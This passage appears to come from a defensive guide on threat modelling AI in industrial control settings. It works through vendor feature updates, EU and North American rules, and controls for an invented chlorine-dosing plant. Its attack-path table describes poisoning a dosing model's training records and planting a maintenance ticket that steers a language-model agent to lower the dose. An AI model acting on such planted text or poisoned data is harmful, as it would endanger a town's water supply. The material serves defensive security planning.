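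CISA's guidance is evidence that suppliers are adding AI, but weaker evidence that these additions have caused harm. It mentions devices with models that predict grid frequency, and it forecasts that future devices will use AI to modify control. It names no products and gives no count of updates that caused problems.

In March 2026, the European Commission published more detailed examples in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. The examples are hypothetical, so they show how a regulator would classify an update but not how often such updates happen.

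Two of the examples are industrial. In one, a dashboard displays trends and alerts from machines but can't control them, until a new version lets it adjust operating parameters and restart machines after a fault. The Commission considers this a "substantial modification", meaning a change that alters the purpose the manufacturer assessed or affects the product's compliance with the Act's security requirements. In the other, a monitoring system is read-only when sold but contains automated control features that the manufacturer has disabled, and a later update enables them. The Commission does not consider this a substantial modification, because the manufacturer's original risk assessment covered the activation and its safeguards.

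For the plant, both updates turn a read-only tool into one that can control equipment. The legal difference between them depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which the utility may never have seen. A utility therefore needs its own test for when to review an update, and before buying a product it should ask which disabled functions the product contains.

In another example, from outside OT, a program encrypts files on the user's own device. After someone discovers a flaw, the manufacturer releases a security update that removes local encryption and sends every file to the manufacturer's remote service. A utility that automatically accepts anything labelled as a security fix would miss a similar change to its pump adviser.

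### Comparing a release with the approved record

The utility can catch such changes by recording what it approved and comparing every release with that record. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends keeping a registry of verified, tested and approved model versions, and testing each new version before use. The record for an operational workflow should also cover functions, connections, data uses and permissions, since these can change while the model stays the same.

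The table compares such a record for the original pump adviser with an invented release note.

| Item | Approved record | Release note | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Recommends when to run the pump | "New assistant answers questions about your pumps" | Keep it off until the team has reviewed it |
| Connections | The plant pushes readings out, and nothing connects in | "Easier setup through our cloud gateway" | Block the gateway at the firewall |
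| Data uses | Trains this utility's model only | "Compare your site with similar utilities" | Opt out in writing |
| Model version | Model 3, tested in March | "Improved forecasts" | Test model 4 on past nights |
| Permissions | No access to the supervisory software | "Send schedules to your control system with one click" | Refuse the permission |
| Security | Login from the office network only | "Fixes a flaw in the login page" | Install promptly |

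The one-click feature adds an arrow from the adviser into the plant on the data-flow diagram. Requiring a click may not protect the pump, because if the adviser's account can write schedules, an attacker who controls the adviser may be able to send one without anyone clicking.

The utility should decide in advance which differences reopen the threat model. Otherwise a busy engineer has to make that judgement afresh for every release. Reasonable triggers for the pump adviser would be:

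- It can write to a plant system, or to something staff act on, such as work orders.
- Data or commands cross a trust boundary by a new route.
- A language model starts reading text that outsiders can write.
- Operating data go to another company or serve a new purpose.
- A new model gives different advice in a situation that could leave the town without water.

For less obvious cases, the Commission's draft offers four questions: does the update add a new route for threats, make a new attack possible, change the likelihood of a known attack, or change its effects?

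The team can reopen the threat model without starting again. If the utility wanted the one-click feature, the team would add the new arrow to the diagram, ask the STRIDE questions about it and revisit the unsafe control actions for the pump. It could leave the analysis of the weather feed unchanged.

The team should compare the old and new models night by night, because average accuracy can hide errors before hot days. Suppose it runs both on 200 past nights, and their recommended start times differ by more than half an hour on 12. If ten of those 12 nights came before hot days, an engineer should look at those ten individually.

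Release notes can also be incomplete. CISA warns that poor transparency from a supplier may hide functions that make outside connections or change engineering workflows. The utility should therefore install the release on a test system first, if it has one, and record the connections it makes and the permissions it requests. CISA also recommends collecting access logs for AI components and tracking which of them send data out, which would help catch a connection that appears later.

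A supplier that hosts the model may update it without giving the utility a release to install. Every week, the utility can send the model data from the same past nights and investigate any change in its answers. This is harder with an assistant because its answers vary even without an update, so the team would have to repeat each question several times.

The approved record can drift, like the tank detector's baseline, because the utility updates it with every change it accepts. If the utility also kept the original record and compared the current product with it once a year, it would see how much the product has changed overall.

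### What to ask a supplier for

CISA and its co-authors want operators to demand several things from OT suppliers, including a contract that requires explicit details of AI features. To help with updates, the contract has to also cover features the supplier adds after purchase.

The supplier should also provide a software bill of materials (a list of the product's components) and explain where it hosts its AI models. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a consultant's account of guidance that the US Department of Energy published on 1 December, points out that a software supplier may run its service on another company's cloud. The customer may then be unable to see everything the service depends on.

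Data terms should state where the supplier will store operating data, which paths the data will take and how the supplier will encrypt it. If the utility doesn't want the supplier to train models on its readings, the terms should prohibit it. They should also cover later uses, or the supplier could start training on years of readings it already holds.

CISA also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Ordinary vulnerability notices may not cover these problems, because there may be no software flaw to report. For example, if the adviser tends to leave the tank too empty before hot days, every utility using that model needs to know.

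Operators should ask whether the product can run on their own premises, or at least without constant access to the supplier's cloud. They can test this by disconnecting it for several days, because software that keeps working for an hour may stop when it next has to check its licence.

CISA wants the operator to control when AI features are on or off. The contract should require updates to preserve that setting. The utility also needs to know what happens when it turns a feature off, since CISA calls for a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff would find it hard to turn a feature off on a busy night if doing so also disabled the pump's ordinary schedule.

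### What a bill of materials cannot reveal

A bill of materials is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a common software component. The utility can search its lists for products that contain the component without waiting for each supplier. Comparing the lists for two releases can also reveal an unannounced change. If the new release of the pump adviser adds a library for connecting to a language model, the utility has good reason to ask the supplier why.

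CISA says that the minimum contents of a software bill of materials are the same for AI as for other software, although a G7 working group has discussed additions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a separate AI bill of materials, or an equivalent document, that lists a model's training-data sources and known limitations. It describes AI-specific formats as still emerging, so documents from two suppliers may be hard to compare.

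Even a complete bill of materials doesn't show how a model behaves. For example, the entry "forecasting model 4" doesn't show that the model gives bad advice before hot days. A bill of materials also doesn't record who can log in, which functions are on or what the supplier does with customers' data, and it becomes wrong as soon as the supplier replaces a hosted model.

Adding a cryptographic hash of the model file doesn't fill these gaps. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, hash checks miss any change made before the supplier published the file.

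### When a small utility can't negotiate

A supplier with thousands of customers has little reason to rewrite its contract for a small town's utility, which may have to accept the standard terms or do without the product. The utility could try buying jointly with other utilities, or at least ask for written answers to the same questions. If the supplier refuses to say where its model runs, the refusal is also useful information.

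The utility can take some protective measures without the supplier's agreement. It grants the accounts on its own supervisory software, so a new write feature can't work if the adviser's account is read-only. It also controls its firewall and can block connections that are not on the approved record. These measures are much weaker if the supplier also runs the supervisory software, or if the product stops working when the firewall blocks its cloud.

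The Department of Energy's voluntary guidance may save a small operator some work. According to Ampyx Cyber, it contains 56 lists of security controls for cloud providers, which a buyer can hand to a supplier. An operator can follow the guidance's process and legitimately decide to change nothing. The department offers US electricity, oil and natural gas organisations free help with using the guidance. The offer doesn't mention water utilities, though they could still use the lists.

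### The case for updating quickly

Suppliers have good reasons to want customers on the latest version. A flaw stays unpatched while a utility reviews the security fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers find the flaw. Supporting many old versions takes staff away from improving the current one. A newer model may also be safer, for instance because it is harder to manipulate with injected text.

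The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, published on EUR-Lex, is consistent with much of this argument. Its recitals (the introductory text) describe prompt installation of security updates as one of the most important steps users can take. Under the security requirements in Prighter's *Annex I*, products must, where applicable, install security updates automatically by default and give users an easy way to opt out or postpone them. The recitals exempt products for which users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations.

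The need for quick security fixes does not justify bundling them with a new assistant. The recitals say manufacturers should provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. If the pump adviser's supplier can't separate them, the utility could install the whole release with the new functions turned off. If they can't be turned off, the utility has to compare the danger of the old flaw with that of the new functions. Restricting who can reach the login page may give it more time to decide.

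Staying on an old version may not be possible for long. The recitals also allow a manufacturer that has substantially modified its software to provide security updates only for the latest version, provided customers can move to it free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware or software. The recital does not mention the cost of a new safety review. A utility that stays on an old version of a dashboard to avoid new control functions could therefore stop receiving security fixes.

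### What the EU rules require, and when

The Cyber Resilience Act applies mainly to manufacturers, so a utility benefits from it indirectly. A substantially modified product counts as a new product, so the manufacturer has to assess its compliance again, though it can reuse tests for the parts that haven't changed. A manufacturer can't avoid this reassessment by packaging a new feature with a security fix, according to the copy of the Act published by Springlex (2024).

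The European Commission adopted its final, non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the test for software updates still depends on changes to the product's purpose, security risk and compliance with the Act.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that the duty covers products already on the market. A model that only gives poor advice may be neither a vulnerability nor an incident of this kind, so the Act does not replace a contract clause on bad advice.

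Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to support products for at least five years, unless people are likely to use them for less time. Orrick adds that substantially modifying a product from before that date does not oblige the manufacturer to bring the whole product into compliance. Much of the equipment now in plants could therefore receive new AI functions without ever meeting the Act's full requirements.

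Hosted AI is another gap in the Act's coverage. Orrick reports that the Act usually doesn't cover software that customers only access remotely, so a pump adviser that operators open in a web browser would probably be exempt. If the utility installs the adviser but it needs the supplier's own cloud to make forecasts, the Act may cover the cloud part as well.

### What the North American grid rules require, and when

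The grid rules apply to the companies that run the power system rather than to their suppliers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC (2025) summarises the three that matter most here:

| Standard | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| CIP-005-7 | Be able to identify and disable suppliers' remote access sessions |
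| CIP-010-4 | Prevent and detect unauthorised changes to its systems |
| CIP-013-2 | Have a written plan for managing supply-chain risk |

These rules give minimum protection to high- and medium-impact systems, whose loss or misuse would do more harm to the grid. How well they limit feature creep depends partly on what a company counts as an authorised change. If an engineer approves version 4.2 without examining its new functions, the change is authorised even though nobody has considered the threats.

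FERC concluded in September 2025 that the supply-chain standards have gaps, and gave NERC until 18 March 2027 to submit new or revised ones. These must also extend supply-chain protections to other devices on the same protected network, which could include an AI server that is not itself a critical control system. FERC had proposed requiring companies to reassess suppliers periodically during a contract, which would suit a product that changes every few months. But it dropped a proposal to make companies check that information from suppliers is complete and accurate, so a company can still rely on an unverified list of AI features, although FERC encourages it to check.

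FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised standards in March 2026, partly to accommodate systems that run several virtual computers on shared hardware. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their start date as 1 April 2028, but also as the start of the first calendar quarter beginning at least 24 months after 26 May 2026, which seems to be 1 July 2028. Companies should therefore confirm the date with NERC. FERC (2026) separately approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for low-impact grid systems.

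None of these standards applies to the hill town's water system, but its utility could still borrow the idea of a switch that disconnects the supplier's remote access, and test the switch before the next update arrives.

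## How is a threat model turned into controls?

A control is a measure that blocks, slows or exposes an attack path, such as a switch that cuts off a supplier's remote access. Even a small workflow can have dozens of attack paths. A utility that buys controls as suppliers offer them may end up with three on one path and none on another, so it helps to choose controls one path at a time.

### From an attack path to a requirement

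The team takes five steps for each path, starting with the paths that lead to the worst harm:

1. Choose where to break the path.
2. Write a requirement that a test can show to be met or not met.
3. Select a control that meets the requirement.
4. Name the test and the person who owns the control.
5. Record the residual risk.

A step shared by several attack paths is a good place for a control. At a waterworks, poisoned records, false readings and an altered recommendation all end in a command to the dosing pump, so a control on that command limits all three. It would not prevent a fitter from isolating the pump because of a false work order, since that path does not involve the command.

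A requirement should be specific enough that two testers would agree on whether the plant meets it. They could check "the controller rejects any dose above 3.0 mg/L" in a few minutes, but "the AI must be secure" is too vague to test. The fictional generator project in the guidance from CISA and its partners includes both kinds of requirement. It caps data collection at 80% of network bandwidth, which a technician can measure, but it also requires false alarms to be "rare", which someone would have to replace with a number before testing.

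The owner has to act when a test fails, so they should have the authority to take the AI out of service. A supplier can run the test but can't accept a risk on behalf of the town, so the manager who is accountable for the plant should sign the record of residual risk.

### What to try first

The best way to break an attack path is usually to remove the connection the attacker needs, because a removed connection needs no monitoring or updates. If the plant needs the connection, the team limits what anyone can do through it, for example by making an account read-only. Detecting misuse is weaker because it works only if somebody responds in time. Recovery comes last because the harm has already begun, but every plant needs a way to recover in case the other measures fail.

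Removing a connection can also do harm, because the link that lets an intruder in may also carry alarms to the engineer on call. 16th Air Force's *NSA releases Cybersecurity Advisory on Ensuring Security of Operational Technology* describes NSA advice to evaluate the risk of connecting office and operational networks, since an intruder who breaks into the office network can use it to reach the plant.

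Many operators may not know which connections they have. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 26% of working AI deployments in OT could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure about another 26%. The AI supplier, the cloud host and the maker of the control equipment each know part of the setup, but according to the survey report, none of them documents whether the whole setup can send commands. The survey's percentages are only rough, but an operator can find out about its own site by logging in to a test system with the AI's account and trying to change a value.

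Old equipment limits the choice of controls because some controllers can't check who sent a command. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and Partners Publish Zero Trust Guidance For OT Security* summarises official advice to use compensating controls in such cases, including closer monitoring and strict access policies. For example, a utility could put a small firewall in front of the controller to block commands from all but one server.

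### Controls that fail with what they protect

A control does little good if the attacker's step it is meant to stop also disables it. This is true of a limit set inside the AI software and of a monitoring model that reads the same historian as the AI.

To check whether an attacker could defeat a control, the team lists what the control needs to work, including its data, software, accounts, network, power and staff. It then compares the list with what the attacker already holds at that point on the attack path. Any overlap is a reason to move the control or add another. Comparing the lists for different controls can also reveal that two controls that look separate on a diagram depend on the same administrator's password.

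Few plants can afford to make all their controls completely independent of one another. A small plant may have one electricity supply and one control engineer, so the team should spend its money on separating the controls that guard against the worst events.

### An invented water plant

This example uses an invented plant, and a real utility would have to work out its own numbers. The plant filters and chlorinates river water for a US town and supplies 10,000 cubic metres a day. An AI model advises on the chlorine dose, the amount the plant adds to each litre of water. One milligram per litre equals one gram per cubic metre, so a dose of 2 mg/L uses 20 kg of chlorine a day.

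Sensors measure the flow, the temperature and cloudiness of the river water, and the chlorine remaining in the water as it leaves the works. The supervisory software collects the readings and stores them in the historian. A one-way gateway sends a copy to the model, which runs on a server in the office network. The supplier retrains the model on these records every month.

The model recommends a dose each hour. The operator reads it on an office screen and types it into the supervisory software, which sends it to the dosing controller. The controller multiplies the dose by the flow to set the pump's speed. An agent built on a language model reads maintenance tickets and opens work orders. It has a login to the supervisory software so it can adjust the dose when equipment is out of service.

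| Attack path | Requirement | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data: an attacker edits old records so that the model learns to recommend too little chlorine in warm weather | No retrained model goes into service without review if it recommends at least 0.2 mg/L less than the old one on any of 50 reference days | The laboratory keeps the reference days on a computer outside the network and compares the models | Retrain a copy on deliberately altered records and see whether the comparison flags it | Chemist |
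| False readings: an attacker makes the outlet sensor read high, so the model recommends less chlorine | An alarm sounds within ten minutes if chlorine leaving the works is below 0.6 or above 3.0 mg/L, even if every reading in the supervisory software is false | A second chlorine sensor with its own alarm | Give the second sensor a weak sample while the main screen shows a normal value | Instrument technician |
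| Misdirected agent: a planted ticket tells the agent to lower the dose | The agent's account can't change a dose or take dosing equipment out of service | Remove the login to the supervisory software, and hold work orders on dosing equipment for a supervisor | Try both actions from the agent's account | Maintenance manager |
| Vendor update: a new version sends doses that the old one would not have sent | The dosing controller rejects doses outside 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L and changes faster than 0.2 mg/L per hour, whatever software sends them | A hard limit in the controller | After every update, send 1.0 and 3.5 mg/L straight to a test controller with the same program | Control engineer |

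Some risk remains on every path. A poisoned model passes the comparison if its errors are smaller than 0.2 mg/L or occur in weather that the reference days don't include. Someone inside the building could tamper with the second sensor. A supervisor could approve a false work order. The hard limit lets through any bad dose between 1.5 and 3.0 mg/L, and the underdosing calculation below shows why that range matters. If the plant manager won't accept one of these risks, the team goes back to the first step and looks for another place to break the path.

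### One-way data transfer

The strictest one-way gateways enforce the direction of traffic in hardware. On the plant side, a transmitter sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the office side. The office side has no transmitter, so an intruder who controls the AI server can't send anything back through the gateway, whatever passwords they hold. A firewall rule that allows only outgoing connections is weaker because someone can change it in software, and replies still travel into the plant.

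A computer receiving data normally confirms that it has arrived and requests anything missing, but it can't do this through a hardware gateway. The sending program should therefore number each batch of readings, and the receiving program should raise an alarm when a number is missing. Otherwise the model may keep using old readings without anyone noticing.

CISA recommends one-way transfer for data going to business networks, and audited staging buffers, where data waits and staff can check what has passed through. At the invented plant, the agent's login defeats the purpose of the gateway because it provides a way in from the office network. Removing the login closes that route and also stops false tickets.

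The gateway doesn't ensure that the readings are accurate or stop an operator from typing in bad advice. Engineers also have to bring software updates into the plant, often on a USB drive or a laptop. Help Net Security reports that 24% of respondents to the SANS survey named such portable media as a way in for attackers, up from 15% a year earlier. A plant that installs a gateway needs to scan these devices too.

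### Sensors the attacker can't reach

The plant's second chlorine sensor draws its water from a different pipe from the first and connects by its own cable to an alarm in the control room. It sends nothing to the historian, so engineers can't plot its readings next to the others, but an intruder in the supervisory software can't change or silence it.

CISA suggests that staff use vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses to check AI outputs. A water plant can also check its chlorine dose by weighing its chlorine store. If the plant treats 10 million litres of water a day at 2 mg/L, the store should lose 20 kg of chlorine a day. If it loses only 15 kg, the real dose has averaged 1.5 mg/L. This check is slow and can miss a short attack, but it doesn't depend on either chlorine sensor. Staff do need to know how much water the plant treated, which they could estimate from the pumps'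 running hours if they distrusted the flow meter.

The team should also decide in advance what staff do when the sensors disagree. A good rule is to treat the disagreement as a sign of a real problem until someone has tested a sample taken by hand. Without such a rule, staff who trust the main screen because it has always been right may assume that the second sensor needs cleaning.

### A hard limit outside the AI

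Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checks between an AI and a controller, including rejecting values beyond what the equipment can safely take, capping how fast a value can change, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes, according to Help Net Security. The dosing controller at the invented plant accepts only values from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L and limits changes to 0.2 mg/L per hour. Both limits apply to the operator's entries as well as to any software, so they also block a 20 typed instead of 2.0.

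For overdosing, the team assumes that the residual, the chlorine left in the treated water, equals the dose. This assumption is cautious because some chlorine reacts with impurities, making the actual residual lower. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* set the US legal limit at 4.0 mg/L and list eye and nose irritation and stomach discomfort as possible effects of higher levels. The plant's ceiling of 3.0 mg/L leaves a margin of 1.0 mg/L.

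The legal limit would make a poor alarm because a plant could have a dangerous day and still comply. In EPA's *Compliance requirements*, a 2007 edition of the rules, compliance depends on a running annual average. If the residual is normally 2.0 mg/L, a whole day at 10 mg/L raises that average to only about 2.02 mg/L.

Now suppose the range limit has failed, perhaps because someone entered the wrong ceiling, and only the rate limit works. An attacker who raises the dose from 2.0 to 4.0 mg/L needs

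(4.0 − 2.0) ÷ 0.2 = 10 hours

The plant has to detect the attack and respond in less time than that. The second sensor's alarm would sound within ten minutes of the dose passing 3.0 mg/L, about five hours into the attack, which leaves nearly five hours to respond. But the attacker may wait until the sensor is out for repair, and detection would then depend on hand samples.

Suppose staff act on any sample above 2.5 mg/L and need one hour to respond. The dose passes 2.5 mg/L after two and a half hours. In the worst case, staff take a sample just before then and don't detect the attack until the next one.

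| Time between samples | Longest time to detect | With one hour to respond | Dose by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 3.5 mg/L |
| 6 hours | 8.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 3.9 mg/L |
| 8 hours | 10.5 hours | 11.5 hours | 4.3 mg/L |

The team chooses to sample every four hours. Sampling once per eight-hour shift is too infrequent once the team allows for a sample taken too early, even though eight hours plus one is less than ten. Sampling every six hours leaves almost no margin, and the calculation leaves out the time that water spends in the tank where the chlorine acts, which delays the warning.

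The rate limit also leaves less time to detect an attack when the dose is already high. An attacker who starts at 3.0 mg/L can reach 4.0 in five hours, and four-hour sampling is too slow to prevent that. The plant needs both limits. When both work, an attack that starts at 2.0 mg/L stops at 3.0 after five hours.

Both limits apply only to the requested dose and can't show whether the pump delivers it. If an attacker doubles the flow reading, the controller doubles the pump's speed, and the water receives 4.0 mg/L even though the requested dose is still 2.0 mg/L. An attacker who can rewrite the controller's program, as the attackers in the Siemens warning could, may remove the limits.

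A smaller pump would help against both attacks. A pump that delivers at most 1.25 kg of chlorine an hour can't dose above 3.0 mg/L at the plant's average flow of about 417 cubic metres an hour. At half that flow it could reach 6.0 mg/L, so the plant would still need the second sensor.

CISA notes that as an operator gains experience, its software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints towards detecting unusual behaviour. Such detection can catch a bad dose within the permitted range. It should supplement the fixed limit, not replace it, because an attacker can gradually shift the learned baseline for normal behaviour.

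### Why too little chlorine needs its own analysis

Treating the chlorine residual as equal to the dose would be dangerous in the case of underdosing, because the water uses up some of the chlorine. The residual is the dose minus this demand, which changes with the river.

| Situation | Dose | Demand | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal day, attacker steers the dose down | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
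| After a storm | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| After a storm, attacker steers the dose down | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 |

(All figures are in mg/L.)

In the last row, the controller has enforced its range correctly, but the town's water has no chlorine left. Raising the lower limit to 2.0 would help on this day, but no fixed dose is enough for every storm.

Under US rules, the residual in water entering the pipes can't stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours, according to eCFR's *Disinfection*. To reach 0.2 after the storm, the dose has to rise from 1.5 to 1.9, which takes two hours at the permitted rate. That leaves staff at most two hours to notice the problem. Sampling every four hours was adequate for detecting overdosing but is too slow here.

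Meeting the 0.2 limit may not be enough either. Treatment must also remove or inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia*, a parasite, and 99.99% of viruses. The chlorine's contribution depends largely on its concentration multiplied by its contact time with the water. Halving the residual from 1.0 to 0.5 halves that product, even though 0.5 is well above the limit. A chemist has to check whether the remaining treatment is enough, especially in cold water, where chlorine works more slowly.

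The team could make the plant stop supplying water whenever the residual is too low. The rules let plants without filters use an automatic shut-off at 0.2 mg/L, unless the state finds that it would create an unreasonable health risk or interfere with firefighting. A shut-off also gives an attacker a new target, since one false low reading could leave the town without water.

This plant instead has a switch at the dosing panel that sets a fixed dose of 2.5 mg/L. That dose leaves a residual of 0.8 mg/L after the storm and 1.5 mg/L on a normal day. The switch has to bypass the rate limit, because raising the dose from 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L at 0.2 mg/L per hour would take five hours. The bypass is safe because the fixed dose is well below 3.0 mg/L. While the second sensor is out for repair, staff leave the switch on and ignore the AI, so it has no influence when they are least able to check it.

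In an emergency such as contamination in the pipes, the plant may need more than 3.0 mg/L of chlorine, so somebody must be able to lift the ceiling. US systems may exceed the legal limit by as much and for as long as necessary to protect public health (EPA, 2015). At this plant, lifting the ceiling takes a physical key at the panel, and the ceiling returns after a set time. A phone call shouldn't be enough to authorise the change, because one in five respondents to the SANS survey had encountered attempts to deceive site staff with faked voices or images. Whoever takes the call should ring back on a known number.

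### When an update moves the limit into the AI

Suppose the supplier releases a version that sends doses to the controller automatically. Its settings page has a range of 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L and a rate limit of 0.2 per hour. The engineer who installs it opens a connection into the plant. The two sets of limits occasionally differ by a rounding error, which causes false rejections, so the engineer also turns off the controller's limits.

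The numbers on the screen are the same and nothing changes in daily use, but an attacker who controls the AI can now widen the range and send a new dose in the same minute. A fault in the AI software could have the same effect, and so could the supplier's next update if it resets the limits to their defaults.

Losing the rate limit also invalidates the sampling plan. One command can then raise the dose from 2.0 to 10 mg/L, the most the present pump can deliver. If the second sensor is out of service and nobody has set the fixed dose, up to four hours can pass before the next sample, followed by an hour to respond. The plant treats about 2,100 cubic metres of water in those five hours.

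If a tester enters 3.5 mg/L on the AI's settings page, the software rejects it both before and after this update. The test in the plant's table instead sends the value straight to a controller, without going through the AI. After the update, a test controller with the new program accepts 3.5 mg/L, and the engineer learns that the hard limit has gone. A requirement that said only "the system limits the dose to 3.0 mg/L" would have allowed either test, but the words "whatever software sends them" rule out the settings-page test.

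### Running without the AI

The fixed dose is a fallback, a simpler way to run the process when staff can't use or trust the AI. The controller still adjusts the pump to the flow, so this is conventional automation. If the controller fails too, staff can set the pump and test the water by hand. CISA wants operators to define thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to cover ways of bypassing or replacing the AI when they write their incident plans. At the invented plant, staff use the switch if the second sensor sounds its alarm or no new advice has arrived for two hours.

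A fallback shouldn't keep the last dose the AI recommended, because an attacker could steer the dose down to 1.5 mg/L and then cut the connection, leaving the plant at that dose. The chemist sets the fixed fallback dose of 2.5 mg/L, so it doesn't depend on the AI server or its supplier. It uses 25 kg of chlorine a day instead of 20, which is acceptable for a few days.

An attacker may also make an AI unavailable without breaking into it. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes attacks that use up a customer's quota of tokens, the small units of text that suppliers use to measure and charge for language model use. Such an attack could stop the ticket agent from working. The agencies advise infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready, and suggest smaller or locally run models for simple tasks.

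Writing a fallback plan is much easier than operating under it. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), only 15% of respondents to a SANS survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. CI Fortify calls for weeks to months of operation without outside connections, though this isn't directly comparable because it may still allow local automation. A plant that has tried neither should start with one shift in which staff turn off the AI, run on the fixed dose, then run by hand, and write down anything they lacked.

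### Should AI touch operational technology at all?

A utility could avoid most of this work by not using AI. In their guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to consider this option before they buy, by comparing AI with other technologies and checking whether an established method already meets the need. The comparison covers security, performance, complexity, cost and safety, as well as the organisation's ability to maintain the system.

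At the invented plant, a conventional controller could adjust the dose using the outlet sensor's readings. If the AI cut chlorine use by 10%, it would save 2 kg a day, or 730 kg a year, but the plant would have to compare models every month, repeat its tests after every update and protect another server. A small town could reasonably decide that the saving isn't worth it. It might decide differently if the model could recognise an approaching storm and raise the dose before the dirty water arrived, because this would protect people as well as save money.

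The guidance is firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Setting a chlorine dose is a safety decision, so the ticket agent should have no part in it. This sentence doesn't exclude the dosing model, which is a predictive model, not a language model. But in the same passage the agencies doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and elsewhere they warn that it may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. The guidance therefore leaves room for the model to recommend a dose, but much less for it to set the dose alone.

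Rob Demain, chief executive of the security company e2e-assure, says the agencies "could go harder and discourage AI use on anything connected to OT" (Watson, 2025, *AI risks intensify cyber threats to critical infrastructure OT*). He argues that the cloud services and software interfaces that come with AI add ways into the plant, and that AI recommendations may override manual checks. The guidance tolerates active control by AI with caution and safeguards, but the article presents it as keeping AI away from any control of OT. Demain is therefore further from the agencies than the article suggests.

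The SANS figures partly support him. If the people responsible for a quarter of working deployments don't know whether the AI can write to the control system, they can't be enforcing careful conditions on what it writes. A ban is easier to check, but a ban on connected AI could still permit a model that reads an exported copy of the data and advises an operator, which was enough for the chlorine attack on the hypothetical waterworks. Extending the ban to all advice would also exclude a tool that warns of a failing pump.

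The case for AI rests mostly on expected benefits. The agencies mention efficiency, better decisions and lower costs, and ExecutiveGov reports that NSA adds resilience to the reasons for adopting it. The targets in the fictional generator project are 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The OT Cyber Coalition wants government to help operators use AI for cyber defence inside OT, a position based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Faster detection would be valuable at a plant where samples are four hours apart, although a second chlorine sensor would provide some of it without AI.

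The argument for excluding an AI is strongest where it can change the process quickly and staff can't run the plant without it, and weakest for a model that uses data from a one-way gateway to predict when a bearing will wear out. An operator that can't tell which of these it has should disconnect the AI and test what the AI's account can do before reconnecting it.

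## How can anyone tell whether a threat model is good enough?

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) describes the activity as four questions, taken from the security engineer Adam Shostack. The last is "Did we do a good enough job?" At a plant, the answer may be no because the threat model is incomplete, rests on false assumptions, relies on controls that don't work, or describes a plant that has since changed. Each problem needs its own check. For example, every control at the invented water plant could pass its test while an attack path that nobody thought of stays open.

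### How many threats do teams miss?

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how well 57 master's students in computer science used STRIDE, the six-category method. Teams of three to five analysed a system that news publishers use to produce and sell digital editions. They had lectures on the method and a catalogue of typical threats to work from. The researchers compared each team's report with the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system.

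| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| System | No security controls | Login and access controls added |
| Average number of parts in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and five wrong ones, and missed 39. The best team missed two, while the weakest found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats. The students rated the method as easy or moderately difficult, and Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the students did not realise how much they had missed. A team's confidence in its own threat model is therefore poor evidence that the model is complete.

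The teams missed more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, and they missed almost three times as many of these as they found. This is worrying for a plant, where losing the service may be the most serious harm.

### Estimating what is missing

A utility has no answer key, but it can ask two teams to analyse the same workflow separately and compare their lists. If team A finds *a* threats, team B finds *b*, and *c* threats are on both lists, then

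estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Ecologists use this calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 threats, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 30, and the teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. If they had only five in common, the estimated total would be 60 and they would have found 30, so about half the threats would be missing.

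The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a threat the first team found than any other threat. In practice, both teams find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the result is better treated as a minimum.

A second team also finds threats that the first one missed. If each team misses 64% and their misses are unrelated, two teams together miss 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%, and three miss 26%. Scandariato and colleagues looked for patterns in the two categories with the most misses and saw no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, which gives some support to the assumption that misses are unrelated. Two teams from the same plant probably share more habits than those students did, so an engineer from a neighbouring utility would be a better choice for the second team.

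The utility can also withhold a few published attacks from the team, then check whether the finished threat model contains them. The Monterrey intruder's route from the office network to the industrial gateway would be a good test. If the route is missing, the team should add it and ask why its method didn't find it.

### Can a language model write the threat model?

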